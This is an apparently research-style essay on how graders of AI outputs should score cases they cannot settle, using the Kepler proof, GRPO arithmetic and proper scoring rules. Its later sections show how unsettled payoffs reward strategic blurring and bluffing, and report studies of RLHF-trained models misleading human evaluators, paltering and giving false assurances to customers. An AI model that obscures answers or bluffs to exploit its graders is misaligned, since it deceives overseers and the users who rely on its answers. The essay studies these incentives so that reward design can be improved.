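# What overseers should output when evidence cannot settle a verdict

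## The grading problem and the possible outputs

Grading means attaching a verdict or a score to a piece of work. Schools grade students, journals grade manuscripts, and AI developers grade their models' answers to measure and train the models. The overseer is the person or program that does the grading. The graded system is the student, author or model that produces the work and adapts to the grades. In an unsettled case, the overseer cannot tell, with the evidence and budget available, whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better. The overseer must still output something, even if only silence, and the graded system learns from that output.

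The proof of the Kepler conjecture is a famous example from mathematics. The conjecture holds that no packing of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed the proof in 1998, in a 250-page manuscript that relied on extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to a dozen referees, who worked on it for years and found no error. They said they were 99% certain, then gave up, exhausted. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the full proof appeared only in 2006, without complete certification from the referees.

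When the referees stopped, they did not know enough to output "right", and nothing they had seen supported "wrong". They could have given no verdict, which is overseer abstention. The case then drops out, or somebody else takes it on. They could also have given partial credit, a score strictly between those for right and wrong. Graders of proofs often do this; *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model to give a whole number from 0 to 7. A 5 on such a scale is hard to interpret because it may stand for a proof with a small known gap, or for a proof that the grader could not follow to the end. If the journal had held two rival proofs and asked which was better, the referees could also have called a tie.

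Another possibility was a default verdict, which stands unless someone shows sufficient reason to overturn it. The Kepler proof passes if the default is to accept a proof until someone finds an error, but fails if the default is to reject it until someone has checked every line. Mathematicians normally follow the stricter rule, but the treatment of Hales's proof was closer to the lenient one.

The remaining option is escalation, which means sending the case to an overseer that takes more work but is more reliable. Hales did this himself in January 2003, when he announced a project to rebuild the proof in proof assistants, programs that accept an argument only when every step follows from the basic rules of a logic. The account of the finished work has twenty-two authors, and one part of the computation takes about 5,000 processor hours to verify. The project showed that Kepler was right,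 but it did not quite settle the verdict on the original manuscript, because Hales and colleagues formalised a revised proof. They do not assert that the original was free of error, and one central estimate in it did contain a mistake, which Hales's side had to correct.

Such cases now arrive in large numbers. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that output on this scale will exceed the human attention available to vet it. The paper is mostly concerned with understanding, and a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem holds can leave much of the work to a proof assistant. But human attention is still in short supply for every manuscript that a person has to read.

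### Why a case stays unsettled

Sometimes a verdict cannot be settled because the question is faulty. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol for comparing models on problems that people can no longer grade whole, treats a question as ill-posed when it is underspecified, inconsistent, or ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) encountered such questions when testing whether language models could prove or refute conjectures from recent mathematics papers. One model refuted a conjecture with a graph consisting of a single point, a case that the conjecture may well have been meant to exclude. The refutation is correct for the conjecture as written but irrelevant if something else was meant, and checking the refutation further will not resolve this. It is more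 sensible to repair the question or drop the case. The protocol in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* drops it, and neither side scores.

Evidence can also be missing. A proof assistant such as Lean may prove a formal statement, disprove it, or finish with neither result. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) states that a lack of formal evidence does not show that an answer is false. An overseer who marks such an answer wrong penalizes the graded system for a gap in the overseer's own tools, so it is better to abstain or escalate to someone who has the missing evidence. But if the graded system left out evidence it could have supplied, as when a proof asserts its main lemma without argument, a low score gives the system a reason to include that evidence next time.

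In the Kepler case, all the evidence was available, but reading it took more effort than the checking budget allowed. A larger budget would settle a case like this, so escalation is the natural output if the answer matters enough to justify the extra work. Less work is needed when errors leave a certificate, a piece of evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test that the overseer can check quickly. Marro and colleagues build their protocol on this. They point out that confirming a whole 50-page proof may be infeasible, but checking whether one disputed step follows from the previous one is often manageable. Their verifier therefore examines a single alleged error within a fixed budget and returns upheld, rejected or unresolved.

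Finally, two answers may be equally good. A tie is then the correct verdict, and escalation would waste money because there is nothing left to find.

These causes are hard to tell apart in practice, and an overseer may not know which one it faces. Marro and colleagues expect that, on the hardest problems, people will be unable to tell a real challenge from an ambiguous question. They also group two of the causes together by calling an answer "obscure" if the verifier cannot check it within budget, whether it makes a major claim without justification or gives a computational proof that takes too long to check. If a critic successfully argues that an answer is obscure, the answering model loses the round. That seems a good rule against unclear writing, but it would have been harsh on the Kepler proof, which was obscure in this sense even though its theorem is true.

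### Reward models, LLM judges, checkers and debates

Developers train a reward model on human comparisons, in which people see two responses and mark the one they prefer. The model learns to predict those preferences, and its prediction serves as the score for new responses. The rating form limits what people can express. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Before training, developers commonly reduce each rating to a choice between the two responses. The trained model returns a number for any text, and that number does not distinguish a middling response from one the model cannot judge.

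An LLM judge is a large language model that grades other models' outputs according to instructions in its prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes judges that score a single response, choose between two, or rank a list. A judge can also add a written explanation, which a reward model usually does not. The prompt determines which outputs are allowed. One template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) allows only three: the first response is better, the second is better, or tie. A judge that cannot tell which response is better can record this only as a tie, so these cases are mixed with those where the two responses are equally good.

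A checker is a program that tests an answer mechanically. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes some that compare a final answer with an answer key and others that execute the response, for example by running code against a set of tests or checking a proof in Lean. The usual output is 1 or 0. A checker that compares strings may give "0.5" a 0 when the key has "1/2", the same score it gives a wrong answer. In effect, its default verdict is "wrong", though perhaps nobody chose that default.

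Debate is a procedure for helping a judge answer a question they could not answer alone. In the simplest version, from *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which agent wins. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The rules don't allow a draw, so a judge whom neither agent has convinced must still name a winner.

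### How a score becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, the overseer scores the answer, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Lambert breaks the adjustment into two factors: the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely, and a number for how good the answer was. The adjustment makes the answer more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

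"How good" usually means "how much better than average", a quantity that researchers call the advantage. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, the comparison is with the model's own other attempts. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and the overseer scores them all. Training then makes the answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, explains. For answer *i* with score *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

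*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores).

An answer's score matters only relative to the other scores in its group. Gupta and Joshi note that a group in which all answers share one score gives no learning signal. If an overseer cannot judge any answer in the group and scores them all alike, the model therefore learns nothing from that prompt.

Mixed groups are the interesting ones. Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt, one right, two wrong and one that the overseer cannot settle. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the unsettled answer scores *u*, the unsettled payoff. The table shows each answer's score minus the group's average. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but never their sign.

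| Treatment of the unsettled answer | Group average | Unsettled answer | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong (*u* = 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Half credit (*u* = 0.5) | 0.375 | +0.125 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Counts as right by default (*u* = 1) | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Drops out of the group | 0.33 | no update | +0.67 | −0.33 |

In this group, half credit trains the model to produce more unsettled answers, even though it looks neutral. If the group had two right answers and one wrong, the same half credit would train the model to produce fewer of them.

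Dropping the unsettled answer has the same effect as giving it the average score of the settled answers. Suppose the overseer instead gave it one third, the average of the other three. The group's average would stay at one third, the unsettled answer would be exactly at that average, and the other answers would be as far above or below it as they are in the last row. An answer that would otherwise have counted as wrong therefore does better if it is dropped. Developers face this choice whenever an answer hits the length limit before it is complete, and Gupta and Joshi describe both penalising such answers and masking them, which means leaving them out of the update.

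The same applies outside GRPO. When a teacher drops a question from an exam, each student in effect gets their own average on the remaining questions as their score for that question. Escalation also produces a reward, determined by what the more resource-intensive overseer eventually decides.

### Two kinds of abstention

The graded system can also answer "I don't know". This admitted ignorance is easy to confuse with overseer abstention because both may appear in a log under nearly the same word. Jenne and colleagues had both in one experiment. They asked the solving model for a proof, a counterexample, or "unresolved", and told it that "unresolved" was acceptable and much better than a claimed proof with a gap. A fresh copy of the model then reviewed each proposed solution and could return "inconclusive" if it could establish neither that the solution worked nor that it failed.

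"Unresolved" is admitted ignorance, and a conjecture with that result went on to another attempt, with a stronger model by the last round. "Inconclusive" is overseer abstention, which left a finished answer without a verdict. Jenne and colleagues told the reviewer of proofs not to use "inconclusive" merely because a proof was difficult. They also drew its boundary differently for proofs and counterexamples. Any substantial unjustified step makes a proof invalid, but flawed reasoning does not invalidate a counterexample, because the object may still refute the conjecture. Researchers on selective prediction, the study of predictors that may abstain, judge this kind of overseer by the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases.

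A model's admission that it doesn't know seldom produces an unsettled case, because the overseer knows it has received no answer. The overseer chooses the reward for this admission separately from *u*, and problems arise when the two are inconsistent. In the protocol of Marro and colleagues, a model that declares failure loses the round. If the model answers and the adjudicators cannot resolve the dispute over its answer, the round drops out of the ranking. An answer that ends in confusion therefore ranks the model higher than an honest admission would. The charge of obscurity closes part of this gap, because a critic who can point to the missing step wins the round. The rest of the gap leaves room for strategic ambiguity, which means making an answer hard to judge because an unsettled case scores better than a clear answer would.

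## When an unclear answer pays better than a clear one

The model below illustrates how high the payoff for an unsettled verdict has to be before strategic ambiguity beats a clear answer. It is simpler than any real overseer.

Suppose a system has an answer that is right with probability *p*. If it states the answer clearly, the overseer can always settle the case, so the expected score is *p*. The system can also blur the answer, for instance by skipping a step, hedging the conclusion or burying the argument in a long computation. The overseer then settles the case with probability *s* and pays *u* the rest of the time, so a blurred answer earns on average

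*sp* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

Subtracting *p* gives the gain from blurring, (1 − *s*)(*u* − *p*). If *s* is below 1, the gain is positive exactly when *p* is below *u*.

The value of *s* does not affect which answers get higher expected scores when blurred. An overseer who reads more carefully raises *s*, which only shrinks the gain from blurring. The table shows expected scores when the overseer settles 40% of blurred answers.

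| Chance of being right | Clear answer | Blurred, *u* = 0 | Blurred, *u* = 0.5 | Blurred, *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

If an unsettled case earns no credit, the system always does worse by blurring its answer. If it earns full credit, as when an answer passes unless someone finds an error, the system does better by blurring every answer that is not certain to be right. With half credit, it does best to blur answers that are less than 50% likely to be right and state the rest clearly. The unsettled pile then fills up with weak answers, for which half credit is too generous. If the overseer later learns how many of them were right and lowers the credit, *u*, to match, the system will blur only even weaker answers, and *u* will have to fall again.

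Dropping unsettled cases still rewards unclear answers, because it in effect gives each dropped case the average of the other scores. If a teacher drops illegible answers, a student gains by scribbling on every question where they expect to score below their average.

The model assumes that blurring hides right and wrong answers equally well. Suppose instead that the overseer settles a blurred answer with probability *s*ᴿ if it is right and *s*ᵂ if it is wrong. Blurring then pays when

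*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) < [(1 − *s*ᵂ) ÷ (1 − *s*ᴿ)] × [*u* ÷ (1 − *u*)].

If an unclear verdict again earns half credit, and blurring leaves 90% of right answers easy to confirm but lets the overseer catch only 20% of wrong ones, a system raises its expected score by blurring any answer that is less than 89% likely to be right. If the overseer can instead confirm 20% of right answers and catch 90% of wrong ones, the threshold falls to 11%. This is a good reason to ask for work whose errors leave certificates, because when an overseer can easily catch most errors, even a fairly generous *u* rewards blurring only when the answer is almost certainly wrong.

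### The cost of paying nothing

Setting *u* to zero penalises honest work that is difficult to check. Suppose a system can produce either a long proof that is 95% likely to be right, but that the overseer can settle only 30% of the time, or a short answer that is 40% likely to be right and always easy to settle. With *u* = 0, the proof scores 0.285 on average and the short answer 0.40, so training favours the worse answer. The proof scores higher once *u* passes about 0.16, but at that level a system also scores higher by blurring any answer with less than a 16% chance of being right. Any *u* high enough to favour the proof therefore also rewards some bluffs, unless the overseer can tell the two apart.

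Experiments suggest that training a model to write reasoning that is easy to check can make it less accurate. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models on grade-school mathematics against small verifier models. A "helpful" prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" prover tried to get incorrect ones accepted. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But the prover trained this way got 60% of problems right, against 80% for a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report this comparison and found a larger gap in their own version, which used a 7-billion-parameter prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Their prover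 reached 22.3%, against 57.0% for a model trained only for correctness. Some of that gap may have arisen because their prover could not reason before writing the proof.

Kim and Lee's remedy is to train one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check, with a penalty for changing the answer. Accuracy stays at 56.9%. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people find them easier to check. The remedy also has limited reach, because the solver learned from an answer key, and an overseer with an answer key seldom faces an unsettled case.

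Rewards for factual accuracy show another way a zero payoff can go wrong. A common method splits a long response into individual claims, searches the web for evidence supporting each one, and scores the response by the share of claims supported. A true claim that the search cannot support counts the same as a false one, so *u* is zero for each claim. The easiest way to score well is to make claims that are easy to support, whether or not anyone asked for them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

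Their measurements support this. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on this score alone raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a stronger model acting as judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. The problem in this run was irrelevance rather than brevity, since the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Chen and colleagues do warn that such rewards produce shorter and less detailed answers, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites the same tendency in earlier work. Adding a term for relevance raised the judge's preference to 54.4%, but that may not fully solve the problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several training methods and found true but irrelevant filler in about two fifths of the long responses. One reward that included a relevance term still rose with the amount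 of filler, because its factuality term outweighed the relevance term.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Some exams, and some rewards for language models, subtract points for a wrong answer. Let a right answer pay *r*, a wrong one −λ and an unsettled one *u*. A clear answer then earns *pr* − (1 − *p*)λ. As before, a blurred answer earns this amount when the overseer settles the case and *u* when not, so the clear answer does better when *pr* − (1 − *p*)λ exceeds *u*. Rearranging gives the general condition:

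*p* > (*u* + λ) ÷ (*r* + λ).

The right-hand side measures how far *u* lies from the payoff for a wrong answer toward the payoff for a right one. When *r* = 1 and λ = 0, it equals *u*.

For *r* = 1 and *u* = 0, the threshold is λ ÷ (1 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 1, the machine should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 3, if it is more than 75% sure. This is a version of Chow's rule, from C. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Under that rule, a machine should reject a case instead of guessing whenever its best guess is less likely to be right than a threshold set by the relative penalties for errors and rejections.

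In Chow's setting, the system rejects cases openly, as the designer wants. The same arithmetic applies when a system avoids the penalty by being unclear, which the designer does not want. Suppose an overseer scores a right answer 1, an unsettled one 0 and a wrong one −3. The harsh penalty is meant to discourage guessing, but it also gives the system a higher expected score for being unclear whenever its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. To remove this incentive altogether, the overseer has to score an unsettled case no higher than a wrong answer, which means setting *u* at −λ or below. The overseer can still give an open "I don't know" a higher score.

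### Bluffing on a verdict that no checker can confirm

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a threshold of this kind in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model must say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, which is an input on which the function fails. Running the function on that input confirms the bug. The model can also answer "correct", but tests cannot confirm this because they can only show that a function is wrong. The model receives a reward of *b* for "correct" whether or not the function is correct, *r* for "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and nothing for "buggy" with an invalid one.

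On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff. The answer is clear, but the overseer cannot settle whether it is true and always rewards it with *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, where *p* is now the model's success rate at finding valid counterexamples. The attempt therefore earns more on average when *pr* > *b*, which is the general condition with *u* = *b* and no penalty.

The same comparison applies in GRPO. If a group contains *n* answers to a buggy program and *k* of them are bluffs, the average advantage of a bluff is [(*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*](*b* − *pr*), and the average advantage of an attempt is [*k* ÷ *n*](*pr* − *b*). Every group that contains both kinds of answer therefore favours bluffs on average if *b* is greater than *pr*, and attempts if it is smaller.

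So far this leaves out the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Teaching a model to say "correct" about those also makes it more likely to say so about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition that includes this effect. To first order, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs exactly when

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *g* × (*W*ₒ*c*) ÷ (*W*ₜ*b*).

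Here *p̃* is the success rate averaged over buggy programs, with most weight on those for which the model's verdict is still uncertain. *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure the remaining uncertainty on buggy and correct programs, respectively. A program that the model labels "buggy" with probability *h* adds *h*(1 − *h*), which is a quarter when both verdicts are equally likely and zero when the verdict is settled. The model loses *c* on average when it labels a correct program buggy. The coupling *g* (*s* in the paper) compares how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on buggy ones with how strongly an update on another buggy program does. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, *W*ₒ and κ fall towards zero, leaving only the comparison of *pr* with *b*.

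Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language, as a controlled substitute for code. A 3-billion-parameter model receives facts and rules and must label a goal "derivable" if it follows from them and "underivable" if it doesn't. "Underivable" needs a checkable list of everything that does follow, while "derivable" earns a reward of *b* = 0.6 even without a proof. Proving the goal takes two or three levels of rules. Some runs start from a "sharpened" model, already trained with a reward only for valid certificates. The code experiments use two models, with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters, and set *b* = 0.3.

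The third setting is grade-school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. "I don't know" has the sure payoff, so the failure is falsely claiming ignorance instead of bluffing. Adding λ to every payoff gives *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ, which turns *pr*/*b* = 1 into Chow's rule. The model starts out 70.1% accurate, so the critical penalty is λ = 2.34.

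The next table gives a range for each starting model's threshold. A run collapses if the model ends up giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the buggy programs or underivable goals, and survives if it does so on at least 60%. In mathematics, the measure is the share of problems the model answers.

| Task and starting model | *p* before training | *pr*/*b* where every run collapsed (seeds) | *pr*/*b* where every run survived (seeds) |
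|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 (1) | 1.07 (2) |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 (3) |
| Code, 3 billion parameters | 0.735 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Code, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.708 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 (2) | 0.94 (1) |

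No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants, though many of the brackets are wide and rest on one seed at each end. The collapses at the lower ends are severe. In mathematics, with a penalty four times the critical one, the model answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems in both seeds, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

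Two starting models survived at ratios slightly below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to *p* changing during training. A checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at them. If it improves quickly enough, *pr* overtakes *b* before bluffs crowd out the attempts, which is the race in the paper's title.

To test the explanation, they compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gives an honest verdict the reward *r* at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, regardless of the certificate. Both rewards have the same expected value at the start, but the lottery's does not rise as the model improves. In nine matched pairs of Datalog runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the checked runs, five survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, all four checked seeds recovered, to between 68% and 85%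 honest, as their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. So actual checking matters, even when a random reward has the same expected value at the start. The margin is narrow, however. On the three-level task at 0.92, none of the three checked seeds got back above 47%.

Just above the threshold, κ is still large at the start, so honesty falls before it rises. On two-level Datalog at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%. The dip was much deeper on code, where at 1.25 one model's honesty fell to 0% and the other's to 7%, and they had recovered only to 39% and 49% when training ended. A developer who looked at either run after 20 steps would probably have concluded that the reward had failed. In the one run trained only on buggy programs, honesty did not dip, but by step 30 the model was also calling every correct program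 buggy.

The same spillover means that *r* can be too high. At a ratio of 2, both code models called about as many correct programs correct as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Each of these four results comes from one seed. They are consistent with the ceiling of about 2.2 predicted from the couplings measured before training.

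Bottman and Oblomkov propose "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with the checker at a ratio safely above 1, then lowers the payoff once the improved model's success rate makes *pr*/*b* exceed 1 at the lower payoff. On the three-level task, they used sharpening as the generous phase and then trained three seeds at a payoff that had been too low for the original model. All three stayed at least 67% honest throughout. When the original model trained at that payoff from the start, its three seeds fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended between 20% and 47%. A single run of the same method on the two-level task also avoided the dip.

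These runs leave out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would lower the threshold for the two-level model to *r* = *b*, so the number 1 does not carry over to every training algorithm. Every model here has fewer than 4 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet how well the threshold predicts the training of a frontier model.

### Do models learn to be vague?

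The experiments on bluffing offer a choice between two explicit verdicts. Evidence that training makes ordinary answers vaguer or harder to check is weaker.

The best-known study is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved. People accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs, up from 29.6%. Acceptance of incorrect answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

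After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which looks like learned obscurity. Evaluators therefore relied on their own tests instead of following the logic, and the programs often passed those tests. But the reward cannot have favored obscurity directly, because it came from running each problem's two easiest tests, and readability doesn't affect a test's result. The harder-to-read code may have been a by-product of training to pass those two tests.

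The experiments themselves are also disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but a failed replication in the only setting they re-ran is a good reason not to rely much on the original numbers.

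Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured vagueness more directly. Their main test is a simulated shop in which an AI assistant has information about products and the customer can see only the price. After RLHF for customer satisfaction, "weasel words" (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) increased by 26.8%, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) by 57.8%. An LLM judge labelled the responses. It agreed fairly well with the majority of human raters, but individual raters agreed poorly with one another.

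Yet the assistant became less vague on the one question the customer cared about, whether a product had the feature they wanted. When an 8-billion-parameter model had no information about the feature, it expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. False assurances that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

This is the opposite of blurring. The simple model assumes that the overseer can settle whether a clear answer is correct. A customer who sees only the price cannot, so a bold claim is as safe as a vague one and more pleasing to hear. The unsettled payoff then depends on how the answer sounds. We should expect a system to be vague when the overseer can check a clear claim, and falsely confident when the overseer cannot.

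Deployed models do give vague answers. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, define "strategic vagueness" as ambiguous or overly cautious language that avoids accountability and claims that could turn out false. They wrote five prompts likely to elicit it and got at least one example from each of three models. These examples do not show how common the behaviour is, or whether training caused it, since the study did not compare the models with their versions before training.

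### Ambiguity without intent

Srivastav and colleagues describe the goal of strategic vagueness as plausible deniability. But a model can produce answers that serve this goal without having it. The derivation doesn't require the model to know *p* or *u*, or even that anyone is grading it. If vague answers to hard questions tend to score higher than clear ones, reinforcement learning will make vague answers more common, regardless of what the model represents about the overseer. The ambiguity is deliberate only if the model represents that a clear answer would probably score worse and blurs its answer for that reason.

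Solutions can become hard to check even when the reward doesn't favor obscurity. Kirchner and Chen found that training a model only for correct final answers can make its written reasoning less legible. The reward depends only on the answer, so legibility can fall without lowering the reward.

There is better evidence about what models know than about what they intend. Before training began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. After ten Datalog runs had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still separated derivable from underivable goals almost as well as before. Liang and colleagues likewise found that their assistant's estimated beliefs had not become much more confused, but its claims had stopped following them. In both cases the model seems to retain the truth without reporting it. That rules out simple ignorance, but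 the internal evidence would look the same whether the model intended to mislead or was following a habit that training had reinforced.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs with a probing method that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. On their own model, it did little better than chance. This may mean that unintended misleading behavior has no internal signature, or only that the probe was built to detect a different one.

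A better test would change the rewards and tell the model. A model that gives unclear answers deliberately should become clearer as soon as it is told that unsettled cases now earn no reward, whereas a reinforced habit should persist until further training removes it. None of these studies ran this test, and none varied *u* for free-form answers to see whether the answers became vaguer.

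## Scoring rules when the truth is only sometimes revealed

A graded system can also state how likely its answer is to be right. This helps in unsettled cases, because an overseer who cannot check a claim can still act on an honest probability, such as 70%. The standard way to give the system an incentive to be honest is to compare its probabilities with the truth later, but that comparison never happens in an unsettled case.

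### Rules that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probability they stated and what turned out to be true. The rule is proper if reporting one's real belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper, but it gives forecasters no incentive to report their real beliefs.

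The most obvious rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the truth, so a report of 70% scores 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. This rule is not proper, because a forecaster who is 70% sure expects 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming certainty.

Weather forecasters had a similar problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system" instead of saying what they thought would occur. His remedy was to add up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. The original score covers every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2. For a single claim, the usual modern version is a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false, where *q* is the stated probability. A forecaster with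 belief *p* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when *q* = *p*. Someone who is 70% sure but says 90% adds 0.04 to their expected penalty.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. The expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which also peaks at *q* = *p*. This rule penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives a true claim zero probability scores minus infinity.

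Infinitely many other rules are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) characterise them all in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, building on a 1971 paper by Savage. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the idea back to a 1956 result by McCarthy, and notes that Savage used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

The characterisation can be illustrated by plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against their belief. For every proper rule this curve is convex, and each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at that report. The line gives the report's expected score under every belief. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so a forecaster who reports something other than their belief never has a higher expected score than an honest one. If the curve has no straight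 stretches, their expected score is always lower, and the rule is strictly proper.

### Dropping the unsettled cases

Now let the overseer score only the claims it can settle. As in the last section, it settles a right claim with probability *s*ᴿ and a wrong one with probability *s*ᵂ. The expected Brier penalty becomes

*ps*ᴿ(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*ᵂ*q*².

This has the same form as before with different weights, so the best report is

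*q* = *ps*ᴿ ÷ [*ps*ᴿ + (1 − *p*)*s*ᵂ].

If a forecast is scored only when the overseer settles the claim, then under every strictly proper scoring rule, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that the claim is true given that the overseer settles it.

Suppose a system believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. The overseer settles 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones, perhaps because a counterexample can show that a claim is false. The probability that the claim is true and gets settled is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that it is false and gets settled is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The system's best report is therefore 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.24), or about 0.54.

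Dropping unsettled cases multiplies the system's honest odds by *s*ᴿ ÷ *s*ᵂ. Here that ratio is one half, so odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 6. An overseer who knew the ratio could undo the distortion, but estimating it requires some knowledge of the truth in unsettled cases.

The usual test of calibration will not expose the problem. It checks whether claims given a probability of 54% are true 54% of the time, and among the settled claims they are. A system that honestly reported 70% would look overconfident.

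Giving unsettled claims a verdict for scoring purposes doesn't help either. The next table shows the best report in the same example under the Brier rule.

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Best report when the belief is 0.70 |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.54 |
| Score them as false | 0.28 |
| Score them as true | 0.76 |
| Score them as half true | 0.52 |

Dropping unsettled cases doesn't change the best report when the chance of settlement depends neither on the truth nor on the report, because every expected score shrinks by the same factor. An overseer who grades a random half of the claims and then runs out of time meets this condition. The overseer can also settle fewer claims in chemistry than in history, as long as true and false claims are equally easy to settle within each field and the system knows which field it is answering in.

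The distortion can be much worse if the report affects whether a claim is settled. Suppose an overseer checks each claim with probability equal to its stated confidence and gives unchecked claims a score of zero. Under a Brier penalty, a system that is 70% sure does best to report 0%, because its claim is then never checked. If the overseer instead scores checked claims as 1 minus the penalty, the same system does best to report 100%, which guarantees a check and scores 0.70 on average, against 0.55 for reporting 70%. Adding 1 to every score would not change the best report, but here unchecked claims don't get the extra 1, so the best report moves from 0% to 100%.

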